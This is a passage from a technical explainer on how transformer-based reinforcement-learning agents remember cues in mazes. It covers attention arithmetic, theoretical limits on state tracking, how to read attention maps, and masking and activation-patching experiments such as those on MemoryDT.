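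The output layer computes a score for each action from the token: 4 × direction for a left turn, −4 × direction for a right turn, and 10 × (sign + corridor) for a step forward. At the junction the scores are 3.96, −3.96 and 0, so the agent turns left. After a right sign, the left and right scores swap. In the earlier cells the head also mixes in some of the sign's direction, but a step forward scores highest there, at 10, so the agent steps forward.

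### Where to look and what to copy

The four matrices do two separate jobs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this visible in small language models by multiplying the matrices together in pairs. If xᵢ is the vector at token i, the score of token j for the query at token i is

xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

and the head adds to token i the vector

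Σⱼ≤ᵢ wᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

The product W_QᵀW_K determines where the head attends, and W_O W_V determines what it copies and where the copy goes. In the example, each product is a 4 × 4 matrix with a single non-zero entry. W_QᵀW_K has a 6 in the junction row and sign column, and W_O W_V has a 1 in the direction row and direction column.

To justify treating the two products separately, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the network once to record every attention weight, then running it again with those weights fixed. In the second run, the head's output is a linear function of the tokens.

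Either part can fail while the other works. If W_V picked out the sign entry instead of the direction, the head would still give the cue a weight of 0.99, but it would write the same number after a left sign as after a right one, and the agent would have to guess.

A trained agent is less tidy than this. No single number in the stream has to stand for "sign", because rotating all the agent's vectors and matrices together would not change its behaviour. In a network with more than one layer, an attention score may also depend on several observations at once.

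### What distance costs

Unless the tokens or the scores carry information about position, the distance between two tokens has no effect on the score. A longer corridor affects the head only by adding tokens that share its attention. Suppose the context holds n tokens: the cue and n − 1 distractors, whose scores are all lower than the cue's by a gap g. The softmax then gives the cue a weight of

w = e^g ÷ (e^g + n − 1)

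and solving for the gap gives

g = ln( w(n − 1) ÷ (1 − w) )

To put a weight of 0.9 on the cue, the head needs a score gap of about 6.1 between the cue and the other tokens when there are 50 tokens, and about 9.5 when there are 1,500. Scaling up the entries of the query matrix by 56% makes up the difference. Each doubling of the corridor's length adds only about 0.7 to the required gap. One head can therefore recall a cue over 1,500 steps fairly easily, once it has learned to tell the cue from a corridor cell.

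If the corridor grows while the gap stays the same, the cue receives less weight. With a gap of 6, its weight falls from 0.99 with 5 tokens to 0.89 with 50 and 0.21 with 1,500. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that a decline of this kind is inevitable when the scores stay between fixed limits, because the weights must spread out towards equal shares as the number of items grows. The scores in a trained transformer have such limits if its set of possible inputs is finite.

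A low attention weight on the cue does not necessarily cause a wrong turn. With a weight of 0.21, the invented agent gives a left turn a score of 0.85 and still turns correctly, because the corridor tokens have values of 0 and only dilute the cue. In a trained network, those values may differ slightly from 0, and the 1,499 small contributions can add up to more than the cue's.

Old signs cause a more serious problem. A larger query raises the newest sign's score above those of the corridor cells, but it raises the scores of identical old signs just as much. If the newest sign ties with r old ones, its weight cannot exceed 1 ÷ (r + 1), however large the query is, which is 0.5 with one old sign and 0.1 with nine. To outweigh nine old signs that all point the other way, the newest sign's score must exceed each of theirs by more than ln 9, or about 2.2. For a weight of 0.9, the difference must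 be about 4.4. Only information about when each sign appeared can create this difference.

A head can pick out the newest sign by favoring recent tokens. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called ALiBi, which lowers each token's score in proportion to its distance. If the signs are ten steps apart, a penalty of 0.23 per step gives the newest sign 90% of the attention that goes to signs, however many old ones there are. But the same penalty lowers the score of a cue 1,499 steps back by about 345. A head that works well in the Endless T-Maze, where each new sign replaces the last, would therefore fail in a long Passive T-Maze.

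### Addressing by content and by position

The invented head finds the cue by its content, since any token with a 1 in the sign entry matches the query. A head can also find a token by its position, counting either from the start of the episode or back from the present. Elhage and colleagues found a few heads in their one-layer language models that attend mainly by position, including one that attends to the present token or the one before it. If the position vectors are made of sine waves, shifting by a fixed number of steps rotates them, and W_QᵀW_K can encode that rotation to select the token that many steps back.

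When every training corridor has the same length, all these methods can work equally well, so success in training does not show which one the agent has learned. Testing the agent in longer corridors distinguishes them. Suppose an agent trains with 50 tokens and learns to give the cue a weight of 0.9.

- If the head finds the cue by content, the weight falls to 0.82 with 100 tokens and 0.47 with 500, so performance should decline gradually.
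- If the head looks 49 steps back, it lands on a corridor cell as soon as the corridor is one cell longer, and the agent has to guess. It fails in shorter corridors as well.
- If the head looks for the first token of the episode, it can in principle find the cue at any distance within the context. But the junction now has a position that never occurred in training, which may spoil the query.

Training on corridors of different lengths prevents the head from using a fixed number of steps to find the cue. Starting the agent at a random point on the map does the same, because the cue then appears at a different time in each episode.

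*Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test without a maze. (POMDP, for partially observable Markov decision process, is the formal name for a partially observable task.) The agent read a string of zeros and ones and had to report whether the first and last digits matched. It was trained on strings of up to 25 digits and tested on strings of up to 57. The transformer handled longer strings better than a linear recurrent network, but it also failed at the greater lengths. Diluted attention is very unlikely to be the whole reason, since a head that gives the first digit a weight of 0.9 among 25 tokens would still give it 0.79 among 57. Unfamiliar positions are a more likely cause, though the experiment does not settle the question.

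To address dilution, Vasylenko and colleagues replace the softmax with α-entmax, which gives a weight of exactly zero to any token whose score falls below a threshold. Extra corridor cells below the threshold would then take no weight from the cue. They also let each head rescale its scores with the logarithm of the context length, the rate at which the softmax gap above has to grow. After training on sequences of 64 tokens, their network reached 95.3% accuracy on a look-up task with 65,000 tokens. It combined heads that use no position information with heads that use ALiBi, a mixture that also helped the softmax versions. The tasks were synthetic rather than mazes, but the results suggest that a network can learn content addressing on short sequences and keep it on very long ones.

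### Combining the cue with a second fact

In a T-maze, the cue alone determines the turn, but in MiniGrid-Memory the turn depends on both the first object (A) and the arrangement of the far objects (B). If A and B are each written as 0 or 1, the agent should turn left when exactly one of them is 1 (their exclusive-or).

Suppose the output layer computes its preference for left over right as a weighted sum, aA + bB + c, where a positive result means left. The two cases that require a left turn give

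a + c > 0 and b + c > 0, so a + b + 2c > 0

while the two that require a right turn give

c < 0 and a + b + c < 0, so a + b + 2c < 0

They cannot both be true, so no choice of a, b and c works. A head that fetches the first object adds A to a stream that already contains B, but a linear read-out can only compute a weighted sum of the two.

Bloom and Bailey wanted the exclusive-or because their small map shows both facts at the first step. Without it, a linear read-out of that one token could have solved the whole task. The exclusive-or also makes both facts matter in every episode, since changing either one reverses the correct turn.

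Elhage and colleagues describe a related error in language models. If one head makes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely, because the current word affects how strongly the head attends to "keep" but not what it copies from it. Similarly, a copied "key" in the maze pushes the agent towards the same turn in either arrangement of the far objects, and the arrangement can change only how strong the push is.

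One solution is the feedforward network, which applies a nonlinear function to the combined token. Two units are enough:

max(0, A + B) − 2 × max(0, A + B − 1)

This is 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output layer can read the correct turn directly from it.

The attention weights can also compute the exclusive-or. If A and B take the values 1 and −1 instead, the exclusive-or is true exactly when their product is −1. An attention score is also a product, of a query and a key, so if the far objects determine the query and the first object determines the key, the cue gets a high score when A and B agree and a low one when they differ. If the cue's value vector favours a right turn and the other tokens' value vectors favour a left turn, the shift in attention produces the correct choice.

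Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, uses the same idea to explain why transformers made no mistakes in a memory test that asked whether a given number had appeared in a list of up to 256 numbers. In theory, attention peaks sharply when the number matches an item and is almost uniform when it does not, so the pattern of weights indicates whether the number was in the list.

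### Retrieval and state tracking

The exclusive-or involves two facts. If a corridor instead contains many switches, each of which reverses the meaning of the sign, the correct turn depends on whether the agent has passed an odd or even number of them. No single token contains the answer, and missing one switch reverses it, so the agent has to track a changing state by combining every relevant step.

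*ALER* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) calls an update "fusion" when the new correct choice depends on both the observation and the old correct choice. If a task requires only retention and rewriting, the latest sign always contains the answer, and one head can fetch it.

A recurrent network can store one number and flip it at each switch. An attention head that weights every cell equally computes only the fraction of cells that contain a switch. One more switch changes that fraction by 0.04 in a corridor of 25 cells, and by less than 0.001 in a corridor of 1,500. The rest of the network has to produce opposite actions from these differences.

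*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that transformers can look back over their whole input, which often turns state tracking into retrieval. For example, an agent that has just passed a landmark can look it up to work out where it is, instead of adding up all its moves since the start.

### Lu and colleagues' case against transformers

Lu and colleagues argue that transformers are a poor general choice for partially observable tasks because of their limits in state tracking. They start from regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a finite number of states can recognise. Any such language can be turned into a task in which the agent sees one character at a time and, at an end symbol, earns a reward for correctly accepting or rejecting the string. A transformer that cannot recognise a language cannot solve the corresponding task.

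Lu and colleagues' first theorem concerns tasks with a maximum length n. It assumes that the network's numbers have on the order of log n bits of precision. It also assumes that two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, which computer scientists widely believe but have not proved. TC⁰ circuits have a fixed depth, while the depth of NC¹ circuits can grow with the logarithm of the input length. A transformer with a fixed number of layers falls within TC⁰, but some regular languages are as hard as anything in NC¹. One of them amounts to tracking the order of five objects as they change places. On these languages, a transformer with fixed depth and a width that grows at most polynomially in n fails at some length. Lu and colleagues knew of no existing task with discrete states in this hardest class, so the theorem does not directly affect the usual gridworlds.

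The second theorem covers parity, the problem with the switches. With softmax attention, changing one earlier input changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by n. If the part of the agent that turns this vector into a decision is Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input, then the effect of one extra switch shrinks as the corridor grows. But an extra switch always reverses the correct turn, so no fixed network of this kind can solve the task at every length.

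This result is weaker than it sounds. It also applies to comparing the first and last digits, which requires only retrieval, so it largely restates the dilution of attention. The constant depends on the learned matrices and can be very large. For a head with a gap of 9.5, e^g is about 13,500, which is why the theorem is compatible with recall over 1,500 steps. The Lipschitz condition also excludes agents that take the action with the highest Q-value, because a tiny difference can reverse their choice. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a hand-constructed transformer that recognises parity in this way.

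The experiments by Lu and colleagues are better evidence of a practical weakness in transformers. They trained Q-learning agents on three regular languages, using a two-layer transformer, an LSTM and a linear recurrent unit (LRU), which updates its state by a linear rule. All three models handled short strings, but on longer ones the LSTM did best and the transformer worst. A larger transformer did not do much better on the five-object language. But in the Passive T-Maze, only the transformer solved the longest corridor. Lu and colleagues say that transformers excel at most pure memory tasks because these require only a limited number of past tokens and some simple logic. The exclusive-or in MiniGrid-Memory fits that description.

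Other work shows that transformers can learn some state tracking. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformer language models to work out the order of objects after a series of swaps. The models consistently learned one of two methods. Both use something like an associative scan, which combines neighbouring swaps, then combines the results, and so on. Merging in pairs takes five rounds for 25 swaps and eleven for 1,500, so a deeper network can track a longer sequence. Lu and colleagues' agents had only two layers, which left them able to do few such rounds.

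Their preferred alternative, the LRU, may have the same theoretical limit. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that state-space models, a closely related family of networks, cannot solve the five-object problem in general. A simple nonlinear recurrent network learned it with one layer.

The closest test in a maze is the Rune T-Maze in *ALER*. The agent sees a left or right cue, then walks down a ten-cell corridor where runes can invert the cue, cancel the next rune, repeat the last one or restore the original cue. Each rune appears with probability 0.8. GTrXL, trained with PPO, succeeded in at least 99% of episodes on four of the five combinations of runes and 92% on the hardest. The LSTM scored between 78% and 100%, with 84% and 78% in the two mazes where the only effective rune is a single inversion. Those two scores are close to the 80% that an agent would get by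 always inverting the cue. GTrXL scored 100% in both mazes, so it must have used the rune as well as the cue.

With so few runes, an agent can fetch the cue and each rune separately and combine them at the junction, so GTrXL's success does not contradict the theorems. It shows that a transformer can learn from rewards to do more than fetch one token.

It also makes GTrXL's failure in the Endless T-Maze look more like a problem of training than of architecture. Both tasks had the same rewards for turns and equally short corridors, but Shchendrigin and colleagues retuned GTrXL for the rune mazes, whereas its Endless T-Maze scores came from the older settings. Even with the new settings, GTrXL never succeeded in a maze with four branches and no runes, which requires only recall. This is probably because a random guess there loses 0.5 on average, while an agent that never chooses a branch loses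 only about 0.2 in step penalties.

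## What attention maps show and what they leave open

An attention map plots, on a square grid, the attention weights wᵢⱼ that one head produces while a trained agent plays an episode. Each row is a step that attends, each column is a step that it can attend to, and the shade of a cell gives the weight. Every row sums to 1, and a causal mask leaves half of the grid empty.

For the invented agent in the five-cell corridor, the map is:

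| Attending step | Cue | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 1 | | | | |
| Cell 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | | | |
| Cell 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | | |
| Cell 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |
| Junction | 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Before the junction, the agent's query is 0, so all available tokens receive equal attention. Attention concentrates on the cue only in the junction's row of the attention map.

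In a longer episode, a vertical stripe marks an observation that many later steps attend to, and a diagonal line marks a head that attends a fixed number of steps back. These shapes depend on the axes. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) plots a Minecraft agent's attention by how many frames back it goes, so a single remembered frame makes a diagonal line and a fixed distance makes a horizontal one.

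### Choices that change the picture

An agent with two layers of eight heads produces 16 attention maps per episode, but a published figure usually shows only one of them or a combination. Suppose one head in a layer gives the cue a weight of 0.9 and the other seven give it 0.02. The layer average is only 0.13, while the maximum is 0.9. Jucys and colleagues took the maximum over all 64 heads of their agent and found strong attention to the last three or four frames and to a few older ones. The separate maps were more varied. One head attended to the previous frame except when the inventory menu was opening or closing, and another attended to roughly every fourth frame. Taking the maximum hides these differences between heads, and the resulting rows no longer sum to 1.

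The layer determines which rows of an attention map can affect the present action. In the last layer, a token's row affects only the prediction at that token, because no later layer can pass the head's output to other tokens. Only the query token's row can therefore influence the present action, so Fang and Rajan left out the last of their model's three layers when they studied how tokens in the supplied record attend to one another.

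A threshold removes faint cells to make a map legible. With a cut-off of 0.2, at most five cells can remain in any row, since the weights sum to 1. The cut-off is also much stricter late in an episode than early. If the tokens in the third row share the weight equally, each gets 0.33 and all three cells stay visible. In the fiftieth row, an equal share is 0.02, so a token with a weight of 0.19 is removed even though it has more than nine times its share.

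A single episode may not be typical, but averaging over episodes is difficult when the cue appears at a different step each time. Fang and Rajan avoided this problem by plotting the average attention weight between two tokens against the maze distance between the places those tokens describe. Over 50 test environments, attention stayed mostly among neighbouring places in the first layer and spread further in the second. These results come from the best of the five networks they trained.

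*One Model, Two Roles* (2026) also uses statistics instead of pictures to describe attention, in a network that solves 30 × 30 mazes. It averages attention over eight heads, counts only the cells on the solution path as queries, and measures how much attention falls within three neighbourhoods of different sizes. Each token is a maze cell and the network sees the whole maze, so the results do not concern memory. But anyone summarising a memory agent's attention must also decide which queries to count and what to call "near".

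### The beacon maps

The best-known attention maps of a memory agent in a gridworld come from the Deep Transformer Q-Network. Esslinger and colleagues tested it on Gridverse Memory, a room with a central hallway. The southern end has beacons of a single colour, and the northern end has two flags of different colours. The agent has to reach the flag that matches the beacons, but it sees only a 2 × 3 patch of cells in front of it. The beacon is the cue, and the junction is the point where the agent has to choose a flag.

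Esslinger and colleagues published three maps, each of one episode. In one 7 × 7 room, the agent saw a green beacon and attended strongly to that observation at every later step, including the step at which it saw the green flag. In the other 7 × 7 episode, the agent came across a yellow flag before seeing any beacon. It passed the flag, found a red beacon and then went to the red flag. Again, it attended to the beacon observation at every later step.

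The map from a 5 × 5 room is more specific. Near the end of the episode, the agent could see only the green flag but needed the blue one. At that step it attended both to the observation with the blue beacon and to its first observation, which had shown where the two flags stood. It then moved backwards to the blue flag. A general tendency to attend to beacons would not explain why the agent attended to the layout of the flags just when it was useful.

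Esslinger and colleagues removed weights below 0.2 from the two 7 × 7 maps. The network has two layers of eight heads, and they do not say which layer or head the maps show, or whether they combined several. They also trained five agents from different random seeds to measure success, but do not say which one played these episodes. The choice of agent could matter a good deal, because some were much better than others. The average success rate in the 7 × 7 room was 75.2% with a standard error of 7.2 points, which for five agents implies a standard deviation of about 16 points.

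None of the maps is described as coming from a failed episode, although about a quarter of the episodes in the 7 × 7 room failed. A map of a failed episode would be useful because, if the beacon's stripe were just as strong there, attention to the beacon could not be what separated success from failure. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared successes and failures in this way in language models told not to produce a certain word. At the moment of decision, the word's mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.012 when the model avoided the word and 0.011 when it produced it.

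The stripe has more than one possible explanation. The agent needs the beacon's colour only when it chooses a flag, yet every step after it sees the beacon attends to that observation. This may be because the choice between searching and heading for the flags depends, at every step, on whether the agent has already found a beacon. A head that copied only "beacon found" would produce the same stripe as one that copied "green".

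Another possibility is that a head attends to anything unusual. Jucys and colleagues showed their Minecraft agent the inventory screen for a single frame during ordinary play, when it was irrelevant to what the agent was doing. One head then attended mainly to that frame for as long as it stayed in the context. Beacons are also rare in a gridworld, so a useful test would be to add a coloured object that has no significance and check whether it also produces a stripe in the attention map.

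Versions of the network without position vectors succeeded in 85.5% of episodes in the 7 × 7 room, at least as often as the standard version. The agent therefore does not need position vectors for this task, which is consistent with an attention head finding the beacon by its content.

### A T-maze with a moving reward

Bramlage and Cortese (2020), in *Attention or memory?*, used attention as the working memory of an agent in a maze modelled on experiments with rodents. The corridors fit in a 9 × 7 grid, and the agent sees the 5 × 5 patch around itself. To keep earning rewards, it must walk a figure of eight, alternating between rewards at the top left and top right. If it visits the wrong side, the maze resets, and the agent must complete a full figure of eight without a reward before it can earn another. The location of the last reward is therefore the cue for the next turn, and each new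 reward replaces the old cue.

The agent receives its last 32 observations and passes them through two attention layers with four heads each. Small convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch, compute the queries, keys and values. Bramlage and Cortese trained the agent with PPO for a million steps, in ten runs with four random seeds, and compared it with a two-layer LSTM. Both agents solved the task consistently, and the attention agent learned slightly faster. The paper shows the scores as learning curves and gives no final figures in the text.

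The main map shows four attention heads at one point in one episode. All four highlight the first sighting of the most recent reward, and two also highlight steps when the agent was walking through the central corridor. A longer sequence shows that this attention persists at every step, not only when the agent has to turn. Bramlage and Cortese conclude that the agent keeps relevant information in focus throughout, as some theories of working memory suggest people do.

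This map has to be read differently from the beacon maps. Bramlage and Cortese's formula compares all pairs of steps in the window and has no causal mask, so an early token can attend to a later one. There also seems to be no single query token. The part of the network that estimates value has 1,025 parameters, the number needed for a linear read-out of 32 numbers from each of 32 tokens plus a constant, and the part that chooses among five actions has five times as many. If the network does read all the tokens, every row of the last layer can affect the next action, and looking only at the row for the present step would miss most of the computation.

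Bramlage and Cortese went further than the map in three ways:

- An agent with a single head earned only a small fraction of the possible score. They take this as a sign that remembering the last reward is not enough and that the agent also needs a more general memory of where it has been. But an agent with one head also has less capacity, and may simply be harder to train.
- They replaced all observations without a reward by random ones of the same kind, and the trained agent failed completely. If they replaced the present view as well, as their description suggests, the agent could no longer see where it was and would have failed with a perfect memory. Agents trained on such input from the start did eventually learn something, possibly by using the time between rewards.
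- When an agent took so long that the reward sighting dropped out of the 32-step window, it chose left or right at random.

The random turns are the best evidence that the agent used its memory, because they came after it lost the old observations that should have guided its choice. They don't show that it relied on the reward sighting in particular, since its other observations from the same part of the maze left the window at about the same time.

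### From attending to remembering

In both studies the agent attends to the cue, but the natural conclusion that it remembers by means of the cue depends on several further assumptions, any of which could be false. The same problem applies to the Key-to-Door attention figure in *Decision Transformer*. If researchers trained an agent to attend to the cue, a bright column in its attention map may show only that the training worked.

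An attention map shows the weights but not the value vectors they multiply, so a large weight does not necessarily mean that the head retrieved much information. For example, a cue with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09 to the head's output, while a corridor cell with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 3 contributes one of length 0.3. Because the weights must sum to 1, a head must distribute them even when no token is useful, and it can put most of the weight on a token whose value vector is nearly zero with little effect on its output.

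Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales gives a more informative picture. Jucys and colleagues also plotted the heads' outputs and noticed some patterns there before finding them in the weights. Such plots still don't show whether a head's output encodes that a beacon was found or that it was green. Telling these apart requires comparing the head's output after a green beacon with its output after a red one.

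The inference also assumes that the token at the cue's position still represents the cue. This is safe in the first layer of an agent that converts each observation into a token separately, but not in higher layers, where the tokens have already exchanged information. Two studies found such mixing in transformers that receive a whole maze as text. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the entire maze from the residual stream of a single token. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) describes first-layer heads that gather the description of each connection between two cells into the punctuation mark that follows it, so a map of the next layer could show strong attention to punctuation. Similarly, in Fang and Rajan's gridworld agent, a token that began as a record of one move also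 came to contain a position and the direction of the goal.

In a T-maze with the sign in the first cell, the causal mask prevents the sign's token from taking in other observations, because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. But the junction token may read a copy of the sign from a corridor token, so low attention to the sign's token in the second layer does not prove that the agent has forgotten the sign. In the Gridverse rooms, the agent may find the beacon after it has seen the flags, and the beacon's token could then carry the layout of the flags as well as the beacon's colour.

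An attention map also doesn't show whether the agent needs a given head. All four heads in Bramlage and Cortese's map highlight the same reward sighting. They may copy different details of it, or they may all copy the same thing, in which case the agent could lose one of them without any effect. Earlier researchers had found that removing one head from the Minecraft agent clearly changed its scores for attacking, but Jucys and colleagues report that the agent completed its tasks just as well without that head.

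Finally, a cue's effect on the action depends on how close the choice already is, though people tend to judge it by the size of the attention weight alone. A cue with a value of 1 and a weight of 0.1 can reverse a turn if the other tokens leave the scores for "left" and "right" only 0.05 apart, but even a weight of 0.9 cannot if the gap is 5. For each frame, Jucys and colleagues switched off 8,192 individual numbers in the heads' outputs, one at a time. This noticeably changed the probability of an attack only in frames where the agent was undecided, and not where the probability was already near 0% or 100%.

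*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of message inserted into a language model's context. The kind that received the most attention did not affect the model's behaviour, and only one of the other kinds did.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers had debated these questions before the maze studies appeared. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks that read a text with a bidirectional LSTM, weight the words by attention and then make a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

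Neither held consistently. For film reviews, the rank correlation in an LSTM between a word's attention weight and the effect of a small change in that word was 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM's correlation is lower because it mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector before attention is applied.

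Jain and Wallace also kept trained networks fixed and replaced the attention weights. In one negative review, most of the original weight fell on the word "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and produced the same verdict, and randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They therefore argue that a picture highlighting "waste" is misleading about why the network reached its verdict.

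Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that the network did not learn those other weights. Its attention was trained together with its other layers, so weights inserted by hand for one review at a time do not belong to any trained model. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that the existence of a second explanation does not make the first one false.

Their experiments gave some support to each side. Forcing all the weights to be equal barely changed performance on sorting news articles, where the score fell from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention weights cannot explain much about that task. On recognising diabetes from hospital records, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706. They then gave the trained weights to a simple network that reads each word in isolation. It scored 0.753 on the diabetes task, against 0.404 with equal weights, so the trained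 weights were evidently higher for words that were useful in themselves.

But Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete models that made similar predictions to the originals while using quite different attention weights. They conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends largely on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, or a faithful one, which matches how the network actually reached its output. Attention weights may offer a plausible explanation that isn't faithful.

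If the first attention layer of a maze agent receives observations that have not yet been mixed, it resembles Jain and Wallace's simpler network, so its map is more trustworthy than a higher layer's.

Their argument from alternative weights applies less well here, as the invented agent illustrates. When the agent reaches the junction after seeing a left sign, an experimenter could replace its attention weights, first with equal weights and then with a shuffled set that gives the 0.99 to a corridor cell.

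| Weights at the junction | Weight on the cue | Score for left | Chance of turning left if the agent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | 3.96 | 98% |
| Equal | 0.20 | 0.80 | 61% |
| Shuffled | 0.002 | 0.01 | 34% |

The last column applies to an agent that samples its action from a softmax of the scores. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action turns left in all three cases. By Jain and Wallace's standard, its attention map would explain nothing, even though the cue is the only source of the correct turn each time. Many words in a film review could support the same verdict, but only one token in this maze contains the sign. The example also shows why an experimenter should compare the scores as well as the chosen actions.

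Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights would be worth repeating in any maze where an attention map is the main evidence. If an agent trained with equal weights does just as well, the task does not require selective attention. That result is plausible for a short corridor with one sign, but not for a chain of corridors with contradictory signs. *Learning to Focus* (De Dios Allegue, He and Oliehoek, 2025) reports a related result for an agent that plays Atari games using a transformer as its model of the game. Training the transformer's heads to distribute attention over past steps along a smooth bell curve raised the average score by 77% relative to the original agent, while hard limits on how far back a head could attend often cut off useful information. The distribution of attention over time therefore affected performance there, but the result does not show which observations the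 agent relied on.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight networks that differed only in random seed to see how much the attention weights would vary. The weights were very stable on one task, but on another they varied widely for one of the two predicted classes. The published beacon and T-maze maps don't include this comparison, so it is unclear whether a second agent with the same success rate would attend to the same steps.

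The two maze studies have an advantage over the work on language because the experimenter knows which observation the agent needs. But this knowledge also makes it easy to read too much into an attention map, since everyone expects to see a stripe on the beacon. Masking tests, which stop the query token from attending to the beacon, can show whether the agent's choice of flag depends on that attention.

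## Masking and patching: testing whether the agent uses what it attends to

If an agent's turn at the junction depends on its attention to the cue, changing that attention should change the turn. An experimenter can test this by rerunning the trained network on the same episode with one part of its computation altered. The learned weights stay the same, so any difference in the action scores must come from the alteration.

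### What each intervention changes

The crudest intervention is to shorten the context until it no longer includes the cue. Bramlage and Cortese's agent lost the cue in a similar way when it took too long, and it then turned at random. But shortening the context also removes everything else from that part of the episode, so a failure shows only that the agent needed something in it.

Attention masking is more selective. The experimenter sets the attention scores of chosen tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those tokens a weight of zero and divides their share among the others. If the agent starts guessing when the junction token cannot attend to the cue, that attention was necessary for the correct turn. The opposite mask lets the junction token attend only to the cue. If the agent still turns correctly, the cue's token was sufficient. Fang and Rajan used both kinds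 of mask, one layer at a time.

Zeroing a head's output tests whether the agent needs that head, regardless of what the head attends to. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and find it slightly more principled to insert the head's average output. In a T-maze, an average over episodes with left and right signs would remove the direction but keep what the two signs have in common, such as the fact that the agent has seen a sign.

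Activation patching replaces one of the network's activations with one from another episode. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. In the clean run, the network processes an ordinary episode, say one with a left sign, and the experimenter saves its activations. The corrupted run uses the same episode with a right sign. The patched run repeats the corrupted episode, but with one activation copied from the clean run. If the agent now turns left, that activation contained enough information about the sign to determine the turn.

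The invented agent in the five-cell corridor, whose only head copies the sign's direction into the junction token, shows how the results differ.

| Change at the junction, after a left sign | Weight on the cue | Left score minus right score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 7.92 |
| The context holds only the last four tokens | none | 0 |
| The junction cannot attend to the cue | 0 | 0 |
| The junction can attend only to the cue | 1 | 8 |
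| The head's output is zero | 0.99 | 0 |
| The head's output comes from an episode with a right sign | 0.99 | −7.92 |

A difference of 0 means the agent no longer prefers either turn. This would also happen if the head carried some other signal that the agent needs before it can turn at all. Only the patch from the other episode reverses the turn, so that result is the best evidence that the head carries the direction.

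The same test would help interpret the ambiguous stripes in the beacon maps of Esslinger and colleagues. An experimenter could take an episode with a green beacon and insert a head's output from an episode with a red beacon. If the head copies the beacon's colour, and not just the fact that a beacon was found, the agent should go to the red flag.

### The restored logit difference

An action's logit is its score before the softmax. Patching experiments usually measure the difference between two logits, here left minus right, and express the effect of a patch as

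restored logit difference = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it brought back the full preference of the clean run.

Suppose an agent has two heads that copy the sign. After a left sign, one adds 0.6 to the direction entry and the other adds 0.2. After a right sign, they add −0.6 and −0.2. With the invented agent's output layer, the left-right difference is 8 times the direction, so it is 6.4 in the clean run and −6.4 in the corrupted run. Patching the larger head gives 8 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 3.2, and the restored difference is

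(3.2 + 6.4) ÷ (6.4 + 6.4) = 0.75

Patching the smaller head gives −3.2, which restores 0.25. The agent turns left after the larger head is patched but still turns right after the smaller one is, so an experimenter who only counted turns would conclude that the larger head accounts for the whole effect.

Probabilities can also mislead. With two possible actions, adding 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of a left turn from 50% to 88% if the agent was undecided, but only from 99.3% to 99.9% if the logit for left was already ahead by 5. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most.

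The formula becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs have nearly the same logit difference, because it divides by a number close to zero. In a patching experiment on language-model agents, *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) leaves out pairs that differ by less than one logit. The same problem can arise in MiniGrid-Memory if the experimenter swaps both the first object and the arrangement of the far objects. The correct turn depends on the exclusive-or of the two, so it stays the same. A useful corrupted episode changes only one of them.

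Patching in only one direction can miss a head that matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests what is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests what is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. Suppose either of two heads can supply the cue by itself, as in an OR gate. Restoring one head in a corrupted run then restores the correct turn, but corrupting one in a clean run has no effect, because the other still works. If the turn instead needs a signal from both heads, as in an AND gate, corrupting either one disrupts it, but restoring just one in a run where both are corrupted does nothing.

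### Patching MemoryDT

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, Bloom (2023) applied activation patching to MemoryDT, a Decision Transformer for the small MiniGrid-Memory map. Bloom uses "instruction" to mean the cue, which is the key or ball beside the starting cell.

Bloom first trained a recurrent agent with PPO until it solved the task reliably, then recorded 24,000 episodes of its play. The agent sampled its actions at a temperature of 1, as in training, for a third of the episodes and at a temperature of 5 for the rest. A temperature of 5 divides the action scores by five before the softmax, which makes the choices much more random. In these more random episodes, the agent left its usual route and sometimes recovered.

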